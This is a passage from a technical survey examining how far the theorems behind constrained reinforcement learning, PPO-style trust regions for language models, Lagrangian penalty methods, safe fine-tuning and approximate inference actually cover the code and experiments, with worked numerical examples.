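CPO still works fairly well in practice despite these differences. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, with five or ten runs for each task. The cost settled almost exactly at the limit on the two simplest tasks and stayed close to it on the others. Most of their plots show the cost with the margin added, but in a separate comparison using the true cost, CPO nearly meets the limit even without the margin.

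The bound allows a cost of up to 200, but the measured cost was around 10. The theorem helps explain why small steps are safer, but the evidence that this program stays within its limit comes from the measurements, which cover only these tasks and settings.

As with held-out data, a user can get a tighter bound on expected cost by testing the finished policy. Each run's total cost lies between 0 and 200, so Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true expected cost is at most 7.7 above the average of 1,000 fresh runs, or 0.8 above the average of 100,000. But this bound covers only the tested policy, and the test runs themselves incur that policy's costs. CPO was also meant to limit costs during learning, which a test at the end can't do.

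### Stricter limits

A limit on the average cost is too weak for some uses. Two recent methods build on CPO to enforce stricter limits, and their code differs from the proved algorithms in similar ways.

Wagner and colleagues aim for a cost of zero. Their idealised update must achieve a fixed share β of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and can use the remaining freedom to increase reward. For finite problems, they prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable level. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best possible at that cost.

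The guarantee for the gradient-based version is much weaker. If the gradients are exact, some short enough step in the chosen direction reduces the cost. That step also doesn't reduce the reward, provided that the direction that lowers cost fastest doesn't itself lower reward. The theorem doesn't specify how short the step must be. The code also differs in its line search, which accepts any step that doesn't raise the estimated cost, even if the step falls short of the share β.

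SB-TRPO had no violation in 98–100% of episodes on the easier tasks and 66–79% on the four hardest. CPO with a limit of zero had no violation in 77–93% of episodes on those four, but its average reward was negative. No method was close to perfectly safe on these tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards at deployment.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a threshold. They use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation σ:

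P(cost ≥ mean + λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²).

To keep this probability at 2%, the mean has to be seven standard deviations below the threshold. Tangri and Calliess's worst-case bound for the update contains the same factor 1/(1 − γ)² as CPO's, but their experiments don't discount costs. With γ = 1, the factor is infinite, so the theorem gives no finite bound for the experiments. They acknowledge that the bound loosens without limit as γ approaches 1 and that it omits estimation error.

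The method still did well. In 82 of 90 training runs, the average probability of exceeding the threshold in the second half of training was at most 2%, which was the target. On two of the three tasks, every run settled outside the program's own constraint, which requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. The mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations below it on one task and 5.0 on the other. Of those 60 runs, 56 still met the 2% target, because Cantelli's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution and the actual distributions were milder.

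At 6.1 standard deviations, a normal distribution would predict a violation roughly once in a billion runs, but the actual rate was about one in 500. The extra caution also lowered the reward. On the same task, this method earned 81, while CPO earned 203 but missed the 2% target in every run.

### PPO and the limit that clipping did not enforce

Most people who train policies today use some version of PPO, a simpler method from 2017, rather than TRPO or CPO. For each action taken, PPO computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the program was pushing it, that action stops contributing to the update. This technique, called *clipping*, is meant to keep the new policy close to the old one without TRPO's heavy computation.

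*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured whether clipping keeps PPO's probability ratios within the limit. On a simulated humanoid, the largest ratio repeatedly exceeded it. This happens because the old and new policies are the same at the start of each update, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first gradient step. That step can go well past the limit, and clipping then removes the incentive to go further but doesn't bring the policy back.

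The average KL divergence, however, stayed below the limit that TRPO used. So PPO kept to a trust region, but not the one in its formula. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the final reward doesn't show whether a method has kept to a trust region, so they had to record the ratios and the KL divergence separately.

They also found that details outside the core algorithm changed the result. The standard PPO code rescales rewards, changes the learning rate during training and makes several other adjustments that the original description barely mentions. The KL divergence rose and then fell during training with these adjustments, but kept rising without them. TRPO's code also differs from its stated constraint, because it limits only the average KL divergence over the states it sampled, rather than the divergence in every state.

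### Trust regions for language models

Versions of PPO are now standard for training language models to reason. Each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and the reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer. There is no discounting, so γ = 1 and the older bounds divide by zero.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a replacement bound for responses of up to T tokens. If the largest reward is 1, the surrogate's error is at most 2T(T − 1)D², where D is the largest total variation between the two policies at any token. This theorem fits the setting, but T is large. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates a classical bound of this form for 4,096 tokens. Even if the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 at every token, the bound on the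 error is 1,677.

Li and colleagues prove several tighter bounds, the best of which gives 4.1 under some further assumptions about how close the policies are. They call this non-vacuous, but that seems too generous, because the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain above 4.1, and no real gain can exceed 1. One of the assumptions, that the total variation between the policies over whole responses is 0.05, is enough by itself to show that the expected reward can't change by more than 0.05.

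The theorem also requires the KL divergence to be small after every text that the model could produce, including those it didn't produce in training. The program can check only the responses it sampled. It discards a whole response if the KL divergence is too high at any token, but Li and colleagues explain that this does not make the condition true. They suggest using the share of accepted responses as a test and keeping it above 70%. That is a reasonable way to detect problems, but even one rejected response shows that the condition is false. In their experiments, discarding responses kept training stable with a threshold of 0.05 on the KL divergence at any token, 500 times the value in the worked example.

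PPO's clipping is particularly poorly suited to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is then 100, so PPO blocks any further increase, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual clipping range, although 19% of the probability has moved.

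DPPO limits the change in probability instead of the ratio. It was more stable than the alternatives in nearly all the reported tests and learned faster. It is still an approximation. The simplest version uses only the token that the model chose, so it can understate the total variation but never overstate it. It also uses only the sampled texts.

### Two copies of the same model

All these theorems assume that the program has the exact probabilities of the policy that produced the data. With language models, the probabilities it has are often slightly wrong. One program, the *inference engine*, generates the responses quickly, and another, the *training engine*, recomputes the probabilities and updates the parameters. Both load the same parameters and should be the same policy, but they compute different probabilities because they add numbers in different orders and round at different points,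 and the result of computer addition depends on the order. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that data meant to come from the current policy is therefore off-policy before any learning has taken place.

For a single token, the difference is usually tiny. But if every token's probability were off by 0.1% in the same direction, the probability of a 4,096-token response would be off by a factor of 60. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point about policy changes in general and proposes a limit that tightens along the response as differences build up.

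Some differences are large even for one token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parts for each token, and a small rounding difference can change which ones. Li and colleagues describe how one engine could then give a token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001.

Many open-source programs define the trust region by distance from the old policy as the training engine recomputes it, instead of from the policy that generated the responses. Qi and colleagues tested both on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model was known to be able to solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO did so when they measured the distance from the inference engine's probabilities. When they switched to the recomputed ones and changed nothing else, the gap between the two engines' probabilities grew and performance collapsed. In another test, they traced a collapse to at most 0.5%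 of the updates, which sharply reduced the probability of a token that the model had been likely to produce.

It is hard to tell how much of an instability comes from the mismatch and how much from the learning method. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit, so researchers can compare the same training with and without the mismatch.

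*FP8-RL* (2026) lists the main remedies. The most common is to reweight each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, usually with a cap on extreme weights. However, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that a token-level weight corrects the choice of the next token but not the chance of reaching the text before it, which the surrogate also left out in the ledge example. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, capping the weights made training collapse sooner.

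Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. For mixture-of-experts models, the training engine can reuse the inference engine's choice of experts. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) examines where each engine rounds, since the two can disagree even when they use the same number format. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes switching both engines from BF16 to FP16, which also has 16 bits but rounds about eight times more finely. It gives another reason to remove the mismatch rather than correct for it. Even when reweighting fixes the gradient, training still finds the parameters that work best in the training engine, but users get the model as it runs in the inference engine.

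## Checking constraints enforced by penalties

CPO recalculates the weight of cost against reward from scratch at every update. A simpler and older way to impose a limit is to subtract a penalty for excess cost from the reward and adjust its size during training. Theorems about this approach also concern the limit, but their guarantees differ, and a summary such as "the method satisfies the constraint" doesn't specify which guarantee was proved.

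### The Lagrangian method

As before, J(π) is a policy's expected reward, C(π) is its expected cost and d is the limit. The program looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is a price on each unit of excess cost. After each policy update, the program changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)).

The price rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise, at a speed set by α.

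The penalty has to be adjustable because a good fixed value is hard to find. Achiam and colleagues tried fixed penalties on the four-legged ant in the circle task. With a penalty of 1, the ant earned high reward but incurred very high constraint costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept those costs low but never learned to earn reward.

Sometimes no fixed penalty singles out the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Suppose a robot can take a risky route, with a reward of 90 and a harm of 50, or a safe route, with zero for both. Expected harm is limited to 25, so the best policy takes the risky route half the time and earns an average reward of 45. If the penalty per unit of harm is below 1.8, the program does best by always taking the risky route, and if it is above 1.8, by never taking it. At exactly 1.8, every policy scores the same, so that penalty doesn't single out the best policy either.

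Suppose the program adjusts the penalty weight λ, starting from λ = 0 with step size α = 0.04, and chooses the best policy for each λ. The risky route raises λ by 1 and the safe route lowers it by 1, so λ goes 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, while the cost goes 50, 50, 0, 50, 0. After 100 updates the average cost is 25.5, and it approaches 25 with more updates. But about half of the policies exceed the limit by 25, and the others earn nothing. A smaller α keeps λ closer to 1.8, but the policy still switches between the two routes.

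A neural network changes more gradually, but the policy and the penalty weight λ can still oscillate. λ rises while the constrained quantity is above its limit, so λ peaks just as the quantity gets back to the limit, and then pushes it well below. Very strict limits are an exception. *ReLOAD* (2023) explains that if the limit is zero, the quantity can never be below it, so λ never falls and the policy gives less and less weight to the task.

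The penalty weight λ can also adjust too slowly when the policy changes. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same kind of trust-region update. The Lagrangian method usually ended with a policy that met the limit. In the circle task, however, the ant stayed roughly within the limit only until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. Violations then spiked because λ couldn't rise fast enough. Starting λ at 1,000 kept the point-mass robot within its limits, but could greatly reduce its reward. They argue that a high starting value isn't a general solution either, since λ may have fallen by the time the robot learns something new.

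### Four promises that sound alike

"The cost is within the limit" could mean any of these:

- The average cost of all the policies met in training is within the limit.
- The final policy's expected cost is within the limit.
- Every policy used during training has an expected cost within the limit.
- Every single run costs no more than the limit.

In the two-route example, only the guarantee about the average holds, and only approximately. Whether the final policy meets the limit depends on when training stops.

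A guarantee that covers every policy still allows very bad runs, because it limits only the expected cost, as it did for CPO. A policy with a 1% chance of a cost of 100 and no other costs has an expected cost of 1, but over 100 runs there is a 63% chance of at least one cost of 100. The limit does constrain single runs if costs can't be negative, because the chance of a cost of x or more is then at most the expected cost divided by x (Markov's inequality). With a limit of 25, this allows a cost of 100 in up to a quarter of runs.

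Rare costs also make the penalty weight λ unreliable. If the limit is 0.5, the same policy breaks it, but a program that estimates the cost from batches of 50 runs will find no cost in 61% of them, and will lower λ each time. The remaining batches raise λ by more, so it rises on average, but it can stay too low for a long time.

### Why so many theorems are about the average

The update rule itself gives a short proof. If λ starts at 0 and never needs the max(0, ·), then after K updates it equals α times the total excess cost. Replacing a negative value with zero can only make λ larger. So

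average excess cost ≤ λ / (αK).

In the two-route example, λ is 2 after 100 updates, so the bound is 2/(0.04 × 100) = 0.5, which is exactly the excess. If λ stays below some ceiling, the average excess shrinks towards zero as the updates continue. Anyone can calculate the bound from a training log, as long as the program doesn't cap λ. If the program uses estimated costs, the bound applies to the average of the estimates.

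To keep λ bounded, proofs often assume that a *strictly feasible* policy exists, meaning one whose cost is below the limit by some margin ξ (Slater's condition). The right value of λ is then at most the reward lost by switching from the best policy to that one, divided by ξ. Here the safe route gives up 45 of reward and has a margin of 25, so the right value of λ is at most 1.8.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) proves an average guarantee for programs that can't see the full state. The program acts on a window of its most recent observations and actions. The theorem assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that the influence of older observations fades by a fixed factor at each step. Its bound on the average violation includes an error from the window, an error from estimating costs,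 and a term that shrinks like 1/√K. The paper states that the guarantee does not ensure that each policy meets the limit or that the final one performs well.

The window error is at most 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ)², where l is the number of past actions in the window and κ is the rate of fading. If γ = 0.9 and each step halves the influence of the past, a window of eight actions gives a bound of 0.78, compared with a highest possible cost of 10. But the program keeps a table with an entry for every window, and the test problem, with five observations and four actions, has about 128 billion windows of that length. In the test, the average violation settled near zero, and closer to zero with longer windows.

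An average guarantee does cover one usable policy, which is to store every policy from training and pick one at random before each run. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that these methods generally need averaging to converge, and works with mixtures of this kind. If a company instead permanently installs one stored policy in each robot, about half of the robots in the two-route example will have a cost of 50 on every run.

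### Violations that cancel

The average hides violations because a policy that stays below the limit makes up for one that exceeds it. A stricter measure counts only the excess. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, define the two side by side:

cancelling violation = Σ (C(πₖ) − d), hard violation = Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − d).

Over the 100 updates in the two-route example, the cancelling violation is 50 and the hard violation is 1,275. The hard violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes, but the cancelling violation never exceeds 50.

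Yu and colleagues prove that both measures grow no faster than about √K over K episodes, even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes. This rules out endless alternation, but the program can still break the limit repeatedly if the violations become rarer or smaller. The bound on the average hard violation shrinks like 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The proof requires that some policy meet the limit in every episode, though that policy need not be strictly feasible. It also assumes that costs and rewards are linear in known features, and that the program receives the whole cost function after each episode, including the costs of actions it didn't take.

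In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026) let the program see only the costs it incurs. If those costs come from a fixed distribution, they also bound the hard violation by about √T over T episodes, without requiring a strictly feasible policy. If the costs can change arbitrarily, they bound only the cancelling violation. The reward guarantee is also weaker in that case, because it compares the program with a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward, where ρ is a safety margin that some policy can keep in every episode. With a margin of 0.25, that fraction is a fifth.

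### Promises about the final policy and about every policy

One way to make the final policy settle is to reward randomness. In the two-route example, this can be done by adding 20 times the policy's *entropy* to the reward. Entropy is 0 when the choice of route is certain and highest when both routes are equally likely. The best policy now changes smoothly with the price, and the costs go 49.5, 44.3, 26.5, 24.6, 25.1 and then settle at 25. The entropy weight has to suit the step size. With a weight of 10 instead of 20, the costs end up alternating between about 43 and 7.

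Theorists call this a *last-iterate* guarantee. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) tested a regularised method and an "optimistic" one, which predicts the next change by extrapolating from the last. A standard method's last policy violated the constraint because the method oscillated. The regularised method oscillated at first and then settled, while the optimistic one hardly oscillated. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) also uses an entropy bonus.

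Regularisation can move the point where training settles. Some methods also pull the multiplier λ towards zero, for example by using C(π) − d − μλ in the update. λ then stops changing when the cost C(π) is μλ above the limit d. With μ = 0.5 in the two-route example, the final policy's cost exceeds the limit by about 0.9, so training would need to use a lower limit to compensate.

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) calculate how many more episodes an algorithm needs if it must never return a policy that exceeds the limit. Their algorithm returns a policy whose reward is, with high probability, within ε of the best. If the policy may exceed the limit by ε, the algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all,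 the algorithm needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the relaxed limit requires 3.2 million episodes. The strict limit requires 320 million if ζ = 2 and 32 billion if ζ = 0.2. The algorithm mixes policies from many updates of λ, so the mixture can meet the limit in expectation even if some of those policies don't.

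To guarantee that every policy used in training is safe, a program needs a safe policy to start from. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability, no policy their program executes exceeds the limit. The program uses worst-case estimates for costs it hasn't yet measured, and it needs a strictly feasible policy whose costs are already known. For a self-driving car, they suggest a cautious rule-based controller. If the policy is known to be safe but its costs are unknown, the program can estimate them without exceeding the limit. If no safe policy is known, the program must first find one in an estimation phase, and the guarantee weakens to a constant bound on the total violation. Readers who see a claim of "zero violation" should therefore check which version the code runs. In every version, the limits apply to expected costs.

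### Constraints that count decisions

Penalties are also common in supervised learning, where the constraint often depends on a count. Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant and approves everyone with a positive score. A fairness rule requires the approval rates of two groups to differ by at most 5 percentage points. Gradient descent can't use this rule directly because a tiny change in the model usually changes no decisions, so the gradient is zero and the program needs a surrogate that changes smoothly.

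*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes two common surrogates. A *linear relaxation* replaces each decision with the score f, so the program compares the groups' average scores. A *convex-concave relaxation* replaces each decision with min(0, f), so only negative scores count.

Both can hold perfectly while the approval rates are far apart. Take ten applicants from each group:

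| | Scores | Average score | Average of min(0, f) | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | nine of +1, one of −9 | 0 | −0.9 | 90% |
| Group B | nine of −1, one of +9 | 0 | −0.9 | 10% |

The penalty is zero for either surrogate, so the training log would not show the 80-point gap in approvals. This is an extreme case, but *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg, 2020) shows that many existing relaxations have this problem, and that a model can satisfy one and still be "surprisingly unfair". The paper proposes a different formulation with guarantees on the fairness of its solution.

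Another repair, which *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) calls the *proxy-Lagrangian* method, updates the model using the gradient of the surrogate but adjusts the penalty weight λ using the actual count from the real constraint. In the lending example, λ would keep rising because of the gap in approvals, and the penalty would keep pushing group B's scores up relative to group A's. But the model and λ no longer optimise the same quantity, so training can't be expected to find an ordinary equilibrium efficiently, and the method guarantees only a weaker kind. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), which applies the idea to several other goals, also relies on a subroutine that finds a nearly optimal model for any given λ, which nobody has for large neural networks.

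*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) proves that adjusting penalty weights on a finite sample can give a solution that is close to optimal and close to meeting the constraints, even when the losses are not convex. For classification, the proof requires that no single input has positive probability and, roughly, that any two models can be combined into one that uses the first in some region of inputs and the second elsewhere. The error grows if the actual models can only approximate such combinations. The guarantee applies only to the loss used in the constraint, even if that loss is a surrogate for the quantity of interest.

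The lender can check the actual rule by counting approvals on held-out applicants. With 1,000 applicants from each group, Hoeffding's inequality gives the difference in approval rates only to within 9.4 points at 95% confidence, which is too imprecise to check a 5-point limit. With 10,000 from each group, the margin is 3.0 points.

### Fine-tuning language models

Developers who fine-tune a language model for a new task often want to limit how much this weakens its safety training. Many of the problems above also arise here, with a much larger model.

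*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that Lagrangian guarantees hold only on average, and that averaging the parameters of a large model's policies is not possible. Storing every version of the model and picking one at random would work in principle, but 1,000 versions of a 16-gigabyte model take up 16 terabytes. The paper instead applies a fixed penalty weight to max(0, C(π) − d), so that cost below the limit is not penalized. This solves the two-route example, because with any weight above 1.8, the best policy takes the risky route exactly half the time. The guarantee still applies to expected cost, and the developer has to choose a large enough weight.

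*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses optimistic updates to get a guarantee for the final model. It also points out that earlier theory assumes each update finds the exact best distribution over responses, which a neural network may not be able to represent.

All of these limit an average over prompts, so the model can get much worse on a few prompts. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) measure how much fine-tuning raises the model's loss on known safe responses. Suppose the loss rises by 2 on 5% of the prompts and stays the same on the rest. The average rise is only 0.1, but the safe response becomes about seven times less likely on those 5%.

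They instead require that the loss rises by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the safety examples. This is a count, so they also need a surrogate, but they choose one that is never smaller than the count. Satisfying it therefore guarantees that the true constraint holds on those examples, unlike the fairness surrogates above. With their settings, the surrogate is ten times the average rise in loss, where a fall counts as zero, and the program keeps it below 0.05. This is much stricter than the count: with 5,000 safety examples, the count would allow 250 of them to get worse by 2, while the surrogate allows only 12.

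The proof that training stays within the limit requires the exact surrogate and gradient, but the practical algorithm estimates both from small batches, so it loses part of this guarantee. If 5% of the examples are over the threshold, a batch of ten contains none of them about 60% of the time. Entesari and Fazlyab say that the noise in these estimates can cause violations, and suggest adding a safety buffer.

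In their tests, half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B on a task of classifying film reviews, a classifier flagged 78.6% of the responses to harmful prompts before fine-tuning, 91.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 77.6% after fine-tuning with the constraint. The constraint kept the model from getting worse, as intended, but the model still gave harmful answers most of the time. The constraint also applies to the probability of fixed safe responses, while users see the responses that the model generates.

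Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, give each training example its own constraint and penalty weight. Compared with a single constraint on the average, this lowered the mean of the worst 5% of constraint values on test data from 0.31 to 0.09 on the safety task and from 120 to 2.4 on a task of ranking search results. Tightening the average constraint on the ranking task didn't help, because the model improved on easy examples and still failed on hard ones.

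The theory behind this method also has conditions that the program may not meet. Neural networks make the problem non-convex, so Hounie and colleagues add a quadratic penalty, but nobody knows in advance how large it must be. They also replace an exact minimisation with a few gradient steps, which is valid if the resulting error shrinks fast enough during training. They don't prove that a model that meets the constraints on the training examples will also meet them on new ones. In their experiments, it mostly did. The model refused all the unsafe prompts in one held-out set, and a classifier rated 96% of its responses to another set as harmless.

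Some developers leave the model unchanged and apply the penalty when it generates text. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate a single penalty weight, λ, from a small calibration set and use it to score responses. If the program scores several complete responses and picks one, this λ corresponds to the solution of the problem with a limit on expected cost. If the program uses the same λ to choose each token, the method is only a heuristic. A developer who switches from scoring complete responses to scoring tokens therefore loses the guarantee, even if the model, λ and the calibration data stay the same.

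## Checking approximate inference

*Inference* means working out what a model implies, such as the most probable labels for an input or the plausible values of an unknown quantity. Exact inference is often too slow, so programs approximate it, usually as one step of a larger algorithm. Some approximations come with their own guarantees, but these don't necessarily mean that a program can learn from the approximate answers or that the uncertainty it reports is right.

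### A good approximation that makes learning impossible

A program that labels the regions of a photograph with words such as sky, grass or water should choose the labels together, because neighbouring regions tend to match. It uses adjustable weights to score complete labellings and looks for the one with the highest score. With 100 regions and five labels there are about 10⁷⁰ labellings, and for many models nobody has a fast way to find the best one. Programs therefore use approximate searches, some of which guarantee a score within a known factor of the best.

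During training, the program runs this search repeatedly and changes the weights when the answer is wrong. *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* (Kulesza and Pereira, 2007) gives two small examples in which training fails only because the search is approximate.

The triangle example has three items, each connected to the other two. Item 1 can take label A or B, item 2 can take B or C, and item 3 can take C or A. Each pair has one label in common, and the score rises by λ₁₂, λ₂₃ or λ₃₁ when the two items in that pair take the same label. Only one pair can do this at a time, because any two pairs share an item, and that item would need two labels at once. The best labelling therefore gives the same label to the pair with the largest λ.

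The approximation is a *linear programming relaxation*, which allows fractional labels, so it can make each of the three items half A and half B. Every pair then half agrees, and the total score is (λ₁₂ + λ₂₃ + λ₃₁)/2. The relaxation gives this answer whenever that score is above the largest λ. The three values add up to at most three times the largest, so the relaxation's score is always within a factor of 3/2 of the best true score. This guarantee is fairly good, but the half-and-half answer contains no information about which pair should agree.

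Now let each λ be a weight times an input number, so λ₁₂ = w₁₂x₁₂ and so on. The inputs (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4) occur equally often, and the correct answer matches the pair with the largest number. Setting every weight to 1 gets all three inputs right with an exact search. With the relaxation and the same weights, the half-and-half answer scores 5 on the first input, while the correct answer scores 4.

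No other weights work either. To get all three inputs right, the correct pair must at least beat the other two pairs each time, so four times any weight has to exceed three times any other. This means that w₂₃ and w₃₁ are both more than three quarters of w₁₂. On the input (4, 3, 3), the half-and-half answer then scores more than

½ (4 + 9/4 + 9/4) w₁₂ = 4.25 w₁₂,

and the correct answer scores only 4w₁₂. The most that any weights can achieve is two inputs out of three, for example with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. More training data would not help.

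### Updates that move the wrong way

In the message-passing example, some weights work with the approximate search, but training moves away from them, much as it did in the w and 2w example.

Four items, two of type A and two of type B, each take the label −1 or +1. Every pair is connected except the two A items, and the connections are so strong that all four items always take the same label. If α is each A item's preference for +1 and β is each B item's, the best label is the sign of α + β. The approximation used is *loopy belief propagation*, in which each item repeatedly sends its neighbours messages that combine its own preference with the messages it has received. This is exact for networks without loops, but in this network the messages travel round loops, so the algorithm counts the same preferences many times. Each B item has one more connection than each A item, so its preference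 counts about 9% more, and the output is the sign of α + 1.089β. If α = 1 and β = −0.95, the best label is +1 but the algorithm outputs −1.

The training set has two examples:

| | α | β | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | w₁ | 0.95w₂ | −1 |
| Example 2 | w₂ | 0.95w₁ | +1 |

With the weights (1, −1), belief propagation gets both examples right, because α + 1.089β is about −0.035 for the first and +0.035 for the second.

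The learning rule is the *perceptron*, which adjusts the weights after each mistake in the direction that should favour the correct label. A mistake on example 1 subtracts (1, 0.95) from the weights, and a mistake on example 2 adds (0.95, 1). The weights start at (0, 0) and the program gets both examples wrong, so the first pass through the data moves the weights to (−0.05, 0.05). With exact search, these weights would label both examples correctly and training would end. With belief propagation, both labels are still wrong, and every later pass adds (−0.05, 0.05) again. After 20 passes the weights are (−1, 1), exactly opposite the solution.

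Both failures show up as training errors, but the training log doesn't show the cause, and a developer might well blame the data before suspecting the search. Kulesza and Pereira note that trying a grid of weights would be slow but would solve the message-passing example.

### A combination that works

The perceptron has a guarantee with the linear programming relaxation. Kulesza and Pereira point out that the relaxation is an exact search over a larger set, which contains all the valid labellings and some fractional ones. Suppose some weight vector w* of length 1 scores the correct labelling at least γ above every alternative in this larger set, for every example. Suppose also that the features of the correct labelling and any alternative differ by at most R. The perceptron then makes at most R²/γ² mistakes.

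The proof bounds the length of the weight vector w from below and above. After each mistake, the program adds the features of the correct labelling to w and subtracts those of its own output. This raises w·w* by at least γ, so after k mistakes the length of w is at least kγ. Each update adds at most R² to the squared length, because the output scored at least as high as the correct labelling. So k²γ² ≤ kR², which gives k ≤ R²/γ².

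This proof requires only one thing of the search, that its output score at least as high as the correct labelling. A nearly optimal score is not enough. Belief propagation fails this requirement in the example above, where it outputs a label that scores lower than the correct one. The relaxation always meets the requirement, but the bound still doesn't apply in the triangle, because no weights score the correct labelling above the fractional one. Kulesza and Pereira also adapt a PAC-Bayes bound to the relaxation, for data that no weights fit perfectly.

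### Variational inference and its objective

Approximate inference is also the usual way to get uncertainty estimates from a Bayesian model. Bayesian statistics combines a *prior*, a distribution that describes an unknown quantity before seeing the data, with the data to get the *posterior*. If the posterior is correct, a 95% interval from it contains the true value 95% of the time, on average over the situations the model describes.

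For most models, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples whose distribution approaches the posterior as it runs, but it can take hours where an approximation takes minutes. *Variational inference* is the main faster alternative. It searches a simple family of distributions for the member q closest to the posterior, measured by KL(q‖posterior). The most common choice is a *mean-field* family, which treats all the unknowns as independent.

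The program can't compute this KL divergence, because it doesn't know the posterior. It can compute, or at least estimate, the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO):

ELBO(q) = E[ ln p(θ, y) − ln q(θ) ] = ln p(y) − KL(q‖posterior).

Here θ stands for the unknowns, y for the data, and the average is over θ drawn from q. The term ln p(y) doesn't depend on q, so raising the ELBO by 1 lowers the KL divergence by 1. But ln p(y) is unknown, and an ELBO of −1,000 is a perfect fit if ln p(y) = −1,000 and a terrible one if ln p(y) = −950. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) calls the ELBO "next to useless" for judging how good the fit is. The ELBO shows when the optimiser has stopped improving, which people easily mistake for accuracy.

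### Too narrow and too wide at once

Suppose a surveyor measures two hills from the same base station, whose height is uncertain. If the station is higher than the surveyor thinks, so are both hills. Let the posterior for the hills' heights be Gaussian, with variance 1 each and correlation 0.95.

The best mean-field Gaussian has the right centre, but it gives each height a variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, which is the variance one height would have if the surveyor knew the other exactly. The variances are too small because the KL divergence, taken in this order, heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. An independent q with the right variances would often make one hill too high and the other too low. The posterior nearly rules out that combination, so the best q is narrow enough to make it rare.

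| | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either height | 1 | 0.0975 | 46% |
| Sum of the heights | 3.9 | 0.195 | 34% |
| Difference in height | 0.1 | 0.195 | 99.4% |

The same fit is therefore badly overconfident about the sum and underconfident about the difference. The optimiser has found the best q in its family and correctly reports convergence. The remaining KL divergence is 1.16, but the program can't calculate it without ln p(y).

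*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for predictions, the relevant error is often that mean-field inference overestimates uncertainty. Textbooks usually warn only that it underestimates uncertainty. The paper's setting is Bayesian linear regression, where the unknowns are the weights and a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the two heights were regression weights, their sum would be the prediction for the input (1, 1) and their difference the prediction for (1, −1).

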